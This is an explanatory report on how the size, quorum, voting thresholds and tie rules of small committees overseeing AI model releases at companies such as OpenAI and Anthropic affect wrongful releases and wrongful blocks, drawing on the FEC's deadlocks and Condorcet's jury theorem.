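# Size, quorum and capture in small committees that oversee high-stakes AI decisions

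## What these committees are and the terms needed to compare them

Companies that build advanced AI systems have begun to give small groups a say in whether to release a new model. Some of these groups are committees of the company's board of directors, and others consist of outside advisers or of staff who read the test results before a launch. Most are recent. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, created a board committee for safety in 2024, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up an outside trust in 2023 with the power to pick some of Anthropic's directors. Where companies name the current members, each group has between two and six.

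Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, listed bioweapon design and cyberattacks among its concerns in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Such a committee can let an unsafe system go ahead (a wrongful release) or stop a system that was safe enough (a wrongful block). The number of members, the number of votes a decision needs and the way members are chosen all affect the balance between these errors.

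Almost all the evidence on how such rules work comes from company boards, juries, central banks' rate-setting committees and panels that advise on new drugs, rather than from AI committees. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the OpenAI committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

### Three kinds of body and one release

A *board safety committee* is a group of directors assigned to oversee safety. Because directors outrank the chief executive, it can have real power to overrule management. An *external advisory panel* consists of people who neither work for the company nor sit on its board, and management can ignore their recommendations. An *internal model review board* consists of employees who review the evidence on a particular model and say what should happen to it.

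OpenAI has both a board committee and an internal review group, the Safety Advisory Group, so a release there shows how the two fit together. Staff test the model and report the results to the group, which judges how dangerous the model's abilities are and how much risk would remain after safeguards, then sends a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place makes the decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that leadership can also decide without the group under OpenAI's safety framework, a public document explaining how the company will find and limit catastrophic risks.

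The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, sits above the chief executive. It can ask for reports, review decisions and stop a launch. These descriptions don't make its approval a condition of release, so it appears to work under a *stop rule*, meaning the project goes ahead unless the committee votes to halt it. Under an *approval rule*, nothing goes ahead unless the committee votes yes. The difference matters most when a committee does nothing, because every model then goes ahead under a stop rule and none does under an approval rule.

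OpenAI's documents differ on who can stop a launch. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the authority to delay a release to the committee "along with the full board". In the framework that Stelling and colleagues read, the committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 gives the committee itself explicit authority to halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The memorandum is the most formal and most recent of the three, so it is probably the best guide. But Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and gave as an example the ability to "request delays", which is much weaker than the power to order them.

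Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a hybrid, but it comes closest to an external panel. The trustees are independent of management and investors, and Anthropic (2026) wrote when Ben Bernanke joined them that they hold no equity in the company. They advise the leadership on major decisions, especially those that involve AI's risks, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its sale of shares to the public, the trust also has one binding power, which is to elect and remove directors who together make up a majority of the board.

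The trust can elect and replace directors, but it can only advise on any given model. A trustee who thinks a model is unsafe can argue with management or try to persuade the other trustees to replace directors, which probably takes longer than a launch does. However, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can block important decisions. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic mentioned only a right to receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a LessWrong writer who went through the company's certificate of incorporation, presumes that the notice lets the trust act through the directors it elects, which would reconcile the two accounts. The trust agreement, which could settle the matter, was not public when loops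 wrote in October 2026.

Anthropic's papers do not make clear what role the board has in release decisions. Under the version of its safety policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and the trust received it with the underlying evidence before deployment. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

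### Seats, members in office, quorum and threshold

Comparing these committees requires four numbers. *Seats* are the places a committee's rules provide for, filled or vacant. *Members in office* are the people who hold a seat at a given time. The *quorum* is the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, and the *voting threshold* is the number of votes needed to adopt it.

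Suppose a committee has seven seats, a quorum of four, and a rule that a majority of the members present carries a motion. If four members attend and vote three to one, the motion passes, and three of the seven members have decided for the whole committee.

The threshold also needs a base to count against, and the choice of base can reverse the result. Suppose one of the seven seats is empty, so six members are in office, and the same four people cast the same votes. Three votes are a majority of the four members present, but not of the six in office or the seven seats, either of which would require four. If the rulebook specifies only "a majority", it is unclear whether the motion passed.

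Whether three votes out of seven is too few depends on what the committee is voting for. If the motion is to halt a model, a low threshold makes wrongful blocks more likely and wrongful releases less likely. If the motion is to approve a model, three members can release it while the other four are absent or opposed. Members may be absent for legitimate reasons, such as *recusal*, which is withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest. *Capture* means that a member or a whole committee serves the interests of those it oversees, through money, appointment, dependence, friendship or pressure. The fewer people it takes to decide, the fewer must be captured to affect the outcome.

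### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The table compares the known bodies. Anthropic has three of them. Its board had seven seats and six directors in office on 7 October 2026, according to loops. Its trust has five seats. Kahn listed four trustees after an appointment on 21 October, and the fifth seat had been empty since August, when a trustee left to become an Anthropic executive. The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from the same month, lists Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, as members.

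The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are based on the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read, and any of these companies may have formed a committee since. The last row covers G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, because it was the only one of the twelve companies they assessed that had a formal risk committee at management level.

| Body | Place in the company | Seats | Members in office | Power over a release | Voting rule in public descriptions |
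|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Directors; sits within the non-profit foundation | Undisclosed | 4 (November 2025) | Binding: can halt | None |
| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Internal | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Advisory: chief executive or delegate decides | None |
| Anthropic, board of directors | Top of the company | 7 | 6 (October 2026) | Binding in general; no explicit role in releases | Chief executive breaks ties |
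| Anthropic, safety and risk committee | Directors | Undisclosed | 2 (October 2026) | Undisclosed | None |
| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside the board | 5 | 4 (October 2026) | Advisory; binding only over who fills four board seats | Trustees elect new trustees by vote; number of votes undisclosed |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |
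| Microsoft | Designated senior executives; no committee named | – | – | Executives decide | None |
| Meta | A leadership team | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None |
| xAI | No committee identified | – | – | Undisclosed | None |
| G42, Frontier AI Governance Board | Four senior officers | 4 | Undisclosed | Unclear: appears to advise and challenge | None |

The last column is nearly empty, and would be emptier if it covered only quorums. OpenAI's 2024 statement names the committee's four members and describes their powers but gives no quorum or threshold. Anthropic's 2023 description of its trust gives no quorum either, and Stelling and colleagues report none for any company. The blank for Anthropic's board is probably the easiest to fill, because the company's shares began trading in November 2026 and companies listed in the United States have to file their bylaws, which normally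 include the board's quorum.

Even without the rules, an outsider can infer some things from the sizes. Two members can only agree or tie, and when one is ill or recused the committee is a single person. OpenAI's four members can split evenly. Anthropic's board could also split evenly while it had six directors in office, which is when the tie-break in the table comes into play.

### The December 2025 assessment

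Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion on a seven-step scale, where zero meant that the framework did not mention the matter, 50% that it covered it moderately with important gaps, and 100% that it could hardly do better. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first pass on governance and another on the remaining dimensions, then two more checked every score for consistency.

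Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, though a company that combined the best provisions found among the twelve would have scored 75%. Only three companies had any risk oversight by a board committee or the board itself, and a stricter count would exclude Anthropic. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% on that criterion. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports and approved policy changes but had no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10% or less.

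Other kinds of body were just as rare. OpenAI scored 90% for its internal advisory group, and the next highest scores were 25%, for Meta and Naver. On oversight outside the board, Anthropic's trust scored 75% and ten companies scored 0%. G42's management committee scored 90%, but that score should count for slightly less because SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

These scores measure documents, so a company with a strong committee but a terse framework scores badly, and one that ignores its detailed framework scores well, as Stelling and colleagues point out. They also describe their benchmark as aspirational, so low totals are no surprise. The more important limit for comparing committees is that the governance criteria cover whether a committee exists, whom it reports to and whether it can challenge management, but not how many members it has or how it votes. OpenAI's board committee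 could earn its 90% with a quorum of four or of one. The scores are also dated. Anthropic lost points for lacking a designated committee, but by October 2026 it had one, with two members.

### What now requires a committee

The firmest requirement applies only to OpenAI. California and Delaware set conditions when they allowed it to adopt a new corporate structure in October 2025, and O'Brien reports that Kolter's oversight was a key part of both agreements. The California memorandum puts safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. It also gives Kolter, who sits on the non-profit foundation's board but not the commercial company's, the right to observe all of the commercial board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. The Safety and Security Committee can also halt releases, and it is the only body in the table whose authority a company has promised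 to a state.

Pressure from the European Union is broader and softer. The AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The Code's safety and security chapter also asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for example to a board committee or another suitable independent body, but it does not set a number of members or a quorum. California's SB-53, a state law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. A company that bypasses a committee written into its framework therefore takes on some legal risk, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

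The White House accord is the newest source of pressure and has the least legal force. SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026, without dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in December. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 each will "aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance". The pledges are voluntary, and the last one commits each company only to aim for a single meeting. Still, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI were among the nine companies that scored 10% or less for board-level oversight in the 2025 assessment, so for four of the six signatories even one such meeting would go beyond what the companies had promised in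 their frameworks.

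## Decide what happens when the committee is tied or does not vote

OpenAI has published no rule for a tie on its four-member safety committee. The effect of a tie depends on whether the committee works under an approval rule or a stop rule.

Suppose a committee's four members split two to two on whether a new model is safe enough to release, and any motion needs three votes. Under an approval rule, the committee votes on whether to release the model. The motion gets two votes and fails, so the company can't release it. Under a stop rule, the committee votes on whether to halt the release. That motion also gets two votes and fails, so the release goes ahead. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, and the wording of the motion decides the result.

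The table runs other votes through both rules, still with three votes needed.

| Members for release | Members against | Approval rule | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Release | Release |
| 3 | 1 | Release | Release |
| 2 | 2 | No release | Release |
| 1 | 3 | No release | No release |
| 2 | 1 (one absent) | No release | Release |
| 1 | 2 (one absent) | No release | Release |
| No meeting | No meeting | No release | Release |

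The rules give the same result whenever three members agree. When neither side has three votes, the launch waits under an approval rule and goes ahead under a stop rule. The stop rule does worst in the sixth row, where the model is launched even though most of the members who turned up wanted to halt it.

The last row, where the committee does not vote, may matter more often than the tie. Under a stop rule, the committee has to hear about a launch, get the test results, meet and vote before the launch date, and management usually controls both the date and the results. A report that arrives too late therefore has the same effect as a vote to release. A company that wants a stop rule can reduce this problem with a notice period, for example by forbidding any launch until the committee has had the results for ten working days. Under an approval rule, management has to get enough members to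 meet and agree, but two of the four members could hold up every model by staying away.

### How OpenAI's arrangement works

OpenAI uses both rules, at different levels. The Safety Advisory Group only recommends, so a launch needs approval from one person, the chief executive or a delegate. This is an approval rule with a committee of one. The advisory group can't block that approval, whether it splits evenly or unanimously advises against the launch.

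The board committee appears to work under a stop rule, meaning that a model approved by the chief executive is released unless the committee halts it. If a halt needs a majority, the model would be released after a 2–2 split. The foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board in September 2026. If he has also joined the committee, a tie would now require an absence or a recusal.

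The default matters more because the directors may have conflicting interests. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the commercial company's board, and that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Under a stop rule, a tie favours the company's commercial interest.

### A committee that Congress designed to split evenly

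The longest record of even splits comes from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. Congress designed it in the mid-1970s with six members, no more than three of them from any one party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* (2009), the commission has therefore had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and it needs four votes to exercise its core functions. A later version of the report (Congressional Research Service, 2009) lists the actions that need four votes, including making or changing a rule, issuing an advisory opinion and approving an enforcement action.

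A finding of "reason to believe" that someone broke the law is an early step in enforcement and can lead to an investigation. A 3–3 vote can therefore end a case before anyone has investigated it. The campaign under suspicion can carry on unless four commissioners vote to act.

The commissioners began to deadlock far more often. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants Congress to change the commission's structure, cites figures that Ann Ravel, then a commissioner, published in 2017. The share of enforcement cases in which commissioners deadlocked on at least one alleged violation rose from 4.2% in 2006 to 37.5% in 2016. Over the same period, the civil penalties the commission collected fell from $5.6 million to $595,000.

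The 37.5% overstates how many cases came to nothing, because a case with five alleged violations counts even if the commissioners split on only one of them. Penalties may also have fallen for other reasons, such as smaller cases, and comparing two single years is sensitive to which years are chosen. But a ninefold rise is hard to explain by the counting method alone. The six seats and four-vote threshold make deadlock possible, but they were the same in 2006 and 2016, so the rise must have come from something else, most likely growing disagreement among the commissioners.

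The same paralysis extended beyond enforcement to audits, regulations and advisory opinions even before the commission lost its quorum in September 2019, according to *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing*, Holman and Winchester's account for the advocacy group Public Citizen.

A 3–3 split at the Federal Election Commission usually decides nothing in law. The old rule stays in force, the person who asked for an opinion gets no answer, and the commission takes no action against the accused. But Election Law Blog's *Nick Confessore in the NYT on FEC 3-3 splits* reproduces a New York Times passage in which campaign lawyers of both parties say they tell clients that a 3–3 split "comes close to official commission policy". The commissioners split so consistently that lawyers could predict which conduct would go unpunished. Staff at an AI company with a stop rule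 could likewise learn which kinds of risk divide the committee and treat those risks as permitted.

Garrett (2015) reports in *FEC Enforcement Process and Issues for Congress* that critics see modest fines, slow procedures and deadlocked votes as evidence that the commission can't enforce the law effectively. Defenders reply that Congress wanted to make enforcement difficult for one party acting alone. With seven commissioners and a simple majority, a party with four seats could investigate its opponents and leave its friends alone. With six commissioners and four votes required, at least one commissioner from outside that party has to agree. More violations go unpunished as a result, but the defenders think biased prosecution would be worse.

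This defence is weaker for a committee that can halt an AI model. The FEC judges politicians who have rivals on the commission, whereas the company or its affiliates usually choose the members of an AI safety committee, so those members are less likely to halt models out of hostility. They are more likely to be biased towards release, and a rule that makes halting difficult does not correct that bias. The same reasoning better supports requiring people who don't depend on the company to agree to a release.

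### Why members who agree can still deadlock

FEC commissioners often disagree about the right outcome. Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020), in *Deadlock on the Board*, show that a board can deadlock even when every director agrees that an available alternative is better than the current policy. In their model, a board votes repeatedly, and a policy adopted today becomes the starting point for the next vote. Directors then have a reason to reject an improvement, because accepting it weakens their position in later bargaining.

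In a simplified version, two directors, Ana and Ben, must both agree before the board changes anything. The current policy is worth 0 a year to each of them. Policy X would be worth 3 a year to Ana and 1 to Ben, while policy Y would be worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben. This year, the board is considering only X.

If Ben accepts X, he gets 1 this year and 1 in every later year, because Ana will never agree to replace X with Y. If he refuses, he gets 0 this year. But next year Y may be on the table, and Ana would accept it because the current policy gives her nothing. Let *p* be the chance that next year's proposal is Y and not X, and suppose that next year's vote is the last and its result stays in force for *n* years. Then:

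- Accepting X now is worth 1 + *n* to Ben.
- Refusing is worth *n*(3*p* + 1 − *p*), which equals *n*(1 + 2*p*).

Ben does better by refusing when *p* is greater than 1/(2*n*). If the result lasts one year, he should refuse only if Y is more likely than not to come up. If it lasts five years, he should refuse if the chance of Y is above 10%. Ana can reason the same way when Y comes up first, so the board may keep a policy that both directors rank last.

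Ben doesn't have to be selfish to hold out for Y. The numbers can be his honest estimates of how much each policy would help the company. The example also fits two findings of Donaldson and colleagues, that long tenure and diversity among directors can make deadlock worse. A director who expects to live with the result for many years gains more by waiting, and directors who value X and Y equally have no reason to wait.

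Giorgia Piacentino, one of the three economists, gives Uber as an example in Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards*. The company went months without a chief executive in the summer of 2017, although everyone on the board seemed to agree that any alternative would be better than none. Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew because the board was "still too fractured". The case fits the model, but quarrels between directors could have caused the same deadlock without any strategic waiting, and one case can't show how common such deadlocks are.

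A safety committee could get stuck in this way over the conditions for a release. Suppose two members want to limit a model to vetted customers, two want closer monitoring of how everyone uses it, and all four think either condition is better than none. If a condition needs three votes and the model otherwise goes ahead, each pair may refuse the other's proposal in the hope of setting the precedent, and the model is released with neither condition. If the release instead needs the committee's approval, the same refusals block it, which gives management a strong reason to offer both conditions. Members are probably more tempted to hold out over standing policies, such as the danger thresholds in a safety framework, than over a single launch, because a policy lasts longer.

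### What an odd number of seats changes

The usual advice is to choose an odd number of members, which prevents ties in yes-or-no votes when everyone votes. If members voted independently and were each equally likely to vote either way, a committee of four would tie 37.5% of the time and a committee of six 31%. Ties are much rarer when the evidence is clear. If each member independently had a 90% chance of favouring release, four would tie in about 5% of votes and six in about 1.5%. Real members influence one another and may vote in blocs, so these figures only illustrate how much the tie rate can vary.

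An odd number of seats prevents far fewer ties than it seems to, unless the committee also has a rule for absences. If each of seven members independently misses one meeting in ten, an even number will be present at about 40% of meetings, usually because exactly one person is missing. For five members, the figure is about 34%.

There is no well-established estimate of how much an odd number of members improves a board's decisions. Boards choose their own sizes, so a simple comparison of odd and even boards would also pick up differences between the companies. The FEC's record doesn't help because the commission has had six seats throughout. The argument for odd numbers is therefore based on arithmetic, which shows only that a committee will reach a decision more often. A seven-member committee that votes 4–3 to release a model is almost as divided as a six-member committee that votes 3–3,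 and one person's vote decided the outcome.

### Anthropic's empty seat

Anthropic's board had seven seats in 2026, but a resignation left it with six directors, an even number. All seven seats were filled on a list that Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, last updated on 18 May. Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, resigned that month, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October.

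The loss removed only one vote in seven, but it changed the balance between the groups that elect directors. Before the offering, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, holders of preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the other four directors. With Kreps, the trust's directors could outvote the rest 4–3. While his seat was empty, a split between the two sides would be 3–3, and the chief executive could break the tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, so the trust's directors could lose a vote that split the board this way. No public account suggests that the board has split like this or that Dario Amodei has used his casting vote.

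A chief executive's casting vote has different effects under a stop rule and an approval rule. If the board must vote to stop a launch, a 3–3 split defeats the motion, so a chief executive who favours the launch doesn't need the casting vote. If the board must approve the launch, a 3–3 split blocks it unless the chief executive uses the casting vote to approve it. An approval rule with this tie-break therefore works almost like a stop rule when the board is evenly divided.

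Anthropic closed its public share offering on 20 November, which made the balance between the trust and the founders more important. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the seven co-founders would receive a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose. The three seats outside the trust's control would then depend on the founders' votes. If the fourth trust seat is empty and the old tie-break still applies, the founders' side would win an even split on the board.

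It is unclear whether either condition still holds. Anthropic publicly announced the trust's appointment of Vas Narasimhan, but it doesn't appear to have announced a successor to Kreps. The prospectus says the trust's directors will make up a majority of the board's *authorized* members, a count that includes empty seats, so this doesn't show that Kreps has been replaced. The tie-break may also have changed, because loops described the certificate of incorporation as it stood before the offering and expected another amendment just before the offering closed. An outsider can check the board's membership in the prospectus section headed "Management" and the tie-break in the amended certificate.

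The trust itself could leave the seat empty. It had four trustees in October, and if they split 2–2 over a candidate, no one would fill the seat. The vacancy could then make a tie on the board possible, and the chief executive might have the deciding vote.

The founders resolve their own deadlocks differently. If a majority of the continuing founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary Class A shares (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). A deadlock therefore hands the decision to other shareholders, which gives the founders a reason to agree.

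### Ways to break a tie

Each remedy gives the decision to someone, and the table shows whom it favours when a four-member committee splits 2–2.

| Remedy | What happens next | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of seats | A fifth member decides | Whoever appoints the fifth member | Fails when one member is absent |
| Casting vote for an independent chair | The chair's side wins | Whoever appoints the chair | Makes one person worth two votes |
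| Referral to a higher body | The full board or another body decides | The majority on that body | Slow, and may bring in directors with commercial interests |
| Automatic delay | The launch waits for new evidence and a second vote | Members who want to wait, for a limited time | Needs another rule if the second vote also ties |

A casting vote is the fastest way to resolve a tie, but its value depends on who holds it. If OpenAI's committee gave one to its chair, Zico Kolter, it would go to a director who has no seat on the commercial company's board. If a chief executive held it, it would go to the person most responsible for the company's revenue. A casting vote can therefore make a committee more or less independent, and when a charter gives it to "the chair", the effect depends on who chooses the chair. It also makes the chair the obvious target for anyone who wants to influence the committee.

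Referral works best when the higher body has less at stake than the committee. The full board of OpenAI's foundation might well have more at stake, because it includes directors who also oversee the business. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, but the company would have to give them power over individual models before a tie could go to them.

A delay is most useful when members disagree about facts. If two members doubt a test result, two weeks of further testing may change their minds. If they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, the second vote will probably look like the first, and the rule for a second tie will decide the outcome. If that rule allows release, management only has to wait. Otherwise, release still requires the committee's approval, and the delay only adds a meeting.

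For models that could cause severe and irreversible harm, the safest arrangement is probably an approval rule under which a tie blocks the release for a fixed period, after which the decision goes to a body without a commercial stake. This will cause more wrongful blocks, and some will be harmful, especially if the delayed model is safer than the one already in use. But a committee can correct a wrongful block at its next meeting, whereas a company that has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it) can't recall every copy. A company that insists on a stop rule could still adopt the delay by letting any two of the four members postpone a launch once, for two weeks, without winning a vote.

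## Calculate what extra members and higher voting thresholds buy

A rule for ties determines what happens when a committee can't decide, but not how often its decisions are right. The usual starting point for calculating that is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half. The members' errors are also independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Under these assumptions, a group with an odd number of members is right more often the larger it is, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. For an odd number of members *n*, the accuracy is

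*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here *k* is the number of members who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If three members are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. With five such members the majority is right in 83.7% of cases, with seven in 87.4% and with nine in 90.1%.

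Each added pair of members improves a committee's accuracy by less than the pair before it. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) derives the exact gain from the fact that two new members can change the result only when the existing members decide by a single vote. The new members correct a wrong decision if both are right and overturn a right one if both are wrong. When each member is right 70% of the time, going from one member to three adds 8.4 percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds 2.7.

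Adding one member to an odd-sized committee doesn't improve its average accuracy, but only trades one kind of error for the other. With three members who are each right 70% of the time and a simple majority, the committee releases 21.6% of unsafe models and blocks 21.6% of safe ones. With four such members and three votes needed for approval, it releases 8.4% of unsafe models and blocks 34.8% of safe ones. The average error is 21.6% in both cases, so the fourth seat on a committee like OpenAI's matters mainly because of how ties are decided.

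### Members who make the same mistakes

The independence assumption is the weak point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes can be dependent even when no voter influences another, as in a secret ballot, though people often assume otherwise. Voters can share evidence, concepts and methods, which makes their errors coincide. Members of an AI safety committee usually read the same test report, written by company staff.

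A simple model shows how much accuracy a committee loses when its members rely on the same signal. Suppose that with probability *c* all members follow one shared signal, such as the report's conclusion, which is right with probability *p*. Otherwise they judge independently, each with accuracy *p*. Overall, the committee's accuracy is *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × *P*(*n*). The table uses *p* = 0.7.

| Members | Always independent | Shared signal half the time (*c* = 0.5) |
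|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85.0% |

Half the time, the committee in the last column is no better than one person, so adding members can never raise its figure above 85%.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for converting correlated members into an equivalent number of independent ones. If the correlation between any two votes is γ, the vote share of *n* members varies around its average as much as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. That number can never exceed 1/γ, so at a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand members are worth only about ten independent ones.

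Measurements on AI models show how much shared errors can weaken a vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that graded about 1,000 items were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in total. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the correct models were often outvoted. People on a committee may share more or fewer errors than models do, and no one appears to have measured this for an AI safety committee.

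The theorem's second problem is that shared evidence can mislead everyone. Each member may then be right less than half the time, in which case adding members makes the committee worse. If a flawed test leaves members only 40% likely to judge a model correctly, a majority vote of five is right 31.7% of the time and a majority vote of nine only 26.7%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as a tension between the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence. Votes look independent only after holding constant everything the voters share, including bad evidence, but then the voters may no longer be competent.

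### When a different kind of member is worth more

The committee of five members who follow a shared signal half the time is right in 76.8% of cases. Adding four more people like them raises this to 80.1%. Instead replacing three of the five with people who are equally accurate but always judge independently raises it to 81.0%, because those three can outvote the other two when the shared signal is wrong.

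Replacing only two members gains nothing in this model, because whenever the remaining three follow the shared signal, their majority decides the vote. So one or two outside members on a committee of five may have little effect on its votes, though they could still persuade others in discussion.

The newcomers can help even if they are slightly worse judges, because they have another source of information. If each of the three is right only 65% of the time, the committee reaches 77.4%, a little more than five similar members who are each right 70% of the time. An engineer who runs separate tests can catch mistakes that a more eminent professor might repeat after reading only the company's test report.

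### Extra members and limited hours

Larger committees also need more working hours. In *More, better or different?*, Arrhenius and Markström (2024) asked whether a fixed amount of time is better given to one person or divided among several. In their basic model, group members divide the time equally and then vote independently. Each person's accuracy starts at chance (50%) and rises steadily with time spent on the question.

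Suppose the budget would bring one reviewer to 80% accuracy. Three reviewers with a third of the time each would reach only 60%, and their majority would be right 64.8% of the time. If they learned twice as fast as the lone reviewer, each would reach 70% and the majority 78.4%, still slightly worse than the lone reviewer. At 2.25 times the speed, the majority would do better, at 81.5%. Arrhenius and Markström found that seven members have to learn more than three times as fast as one person, and eleven more than four times as fast.

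Members might learn faster together if each knows something the others need, as when a geologist tells a railway engineer which bridge designs the ground won't support. Larger groups also do better when extra time no longer makes individuals more accurate. If each person's accuracy peaks at 67%, a majority vote of three reaches 74%.

The budget model fits a company that pays for expert hours, briefings and support staff. When the limit is a fixed deadline instead, extra members do help, because several directors can read the same results over the same weekend without taking time from each other. Even then, Arrhenius and Markström calculate that one expert who learns about 2.2 times as fast as seven non-experts will outperform them early on. If members get only a few hours with the evidence, a company may gain more by giving each of them a technical assistant than by adding seats.

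### What a higher threshold does to the two errors

So far the committee has needed a simple majority. The next table shows what happens when a five-member committee under an approval rule needs more or fewer votes. Each member votes yes on 70% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, independently of the others.

| Yes votes needed | Wrongful releases (share of unsafe models) | Wrongful blocks (share of safe models) |
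|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 83.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83.2% |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four cuts wrongful releases to a fifth of their former rate, but the committee then blocks almost half of safe models. Changing the threshold only trades one error for the other. If everyone votes, the same numbers apply to a stop rule, because requiring four votes to approve is equivalent to letting any two members halt a release. Likewise, requiring four votes to halt is equivalent to letting any two members approve.

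### Deriving the threshold from the costs

The right row depends on how bad each error is. Let *L* be how many times worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful block, and suppose the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe before the vote. Each yes vote multiplies the odds that it is safe by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 7/3 at 70% accuracy, and each no vote divides them by the same number. After a vote with *m* more yes votes than no votes, the odds are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵐ to 1.

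A release is worth its risk only if these odds are greater than *L*. Taking logarithms gives the rule:

*m* > ln(*L*) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

If a wrongful release is 10 times worse, the margin must exceed 2.72. A 3–2 vote has a margin of 1 and fails, while a 4–1 vote has a margin of 3 and passes, so the committee should require four votes out of five. If a wrongful release is 100 times worse, the margin must exceed 5.44, and even a 5–0 vote isn't enough because it makes the odds only about 69 to 1 in favour of safety. On these assumptions, the company shouldn't release any model based on the committee's vote alone.

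If members are independent and equally accurate, the strength of a vote as evidence depends only on its margin, so an 8–6 vote is no stronger than a 2–0 vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but that after an 8–6 split the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. Under a charter that requires "a majority", the strength of the evidence behind a decision can therefore vary widely with who attends and how they split.

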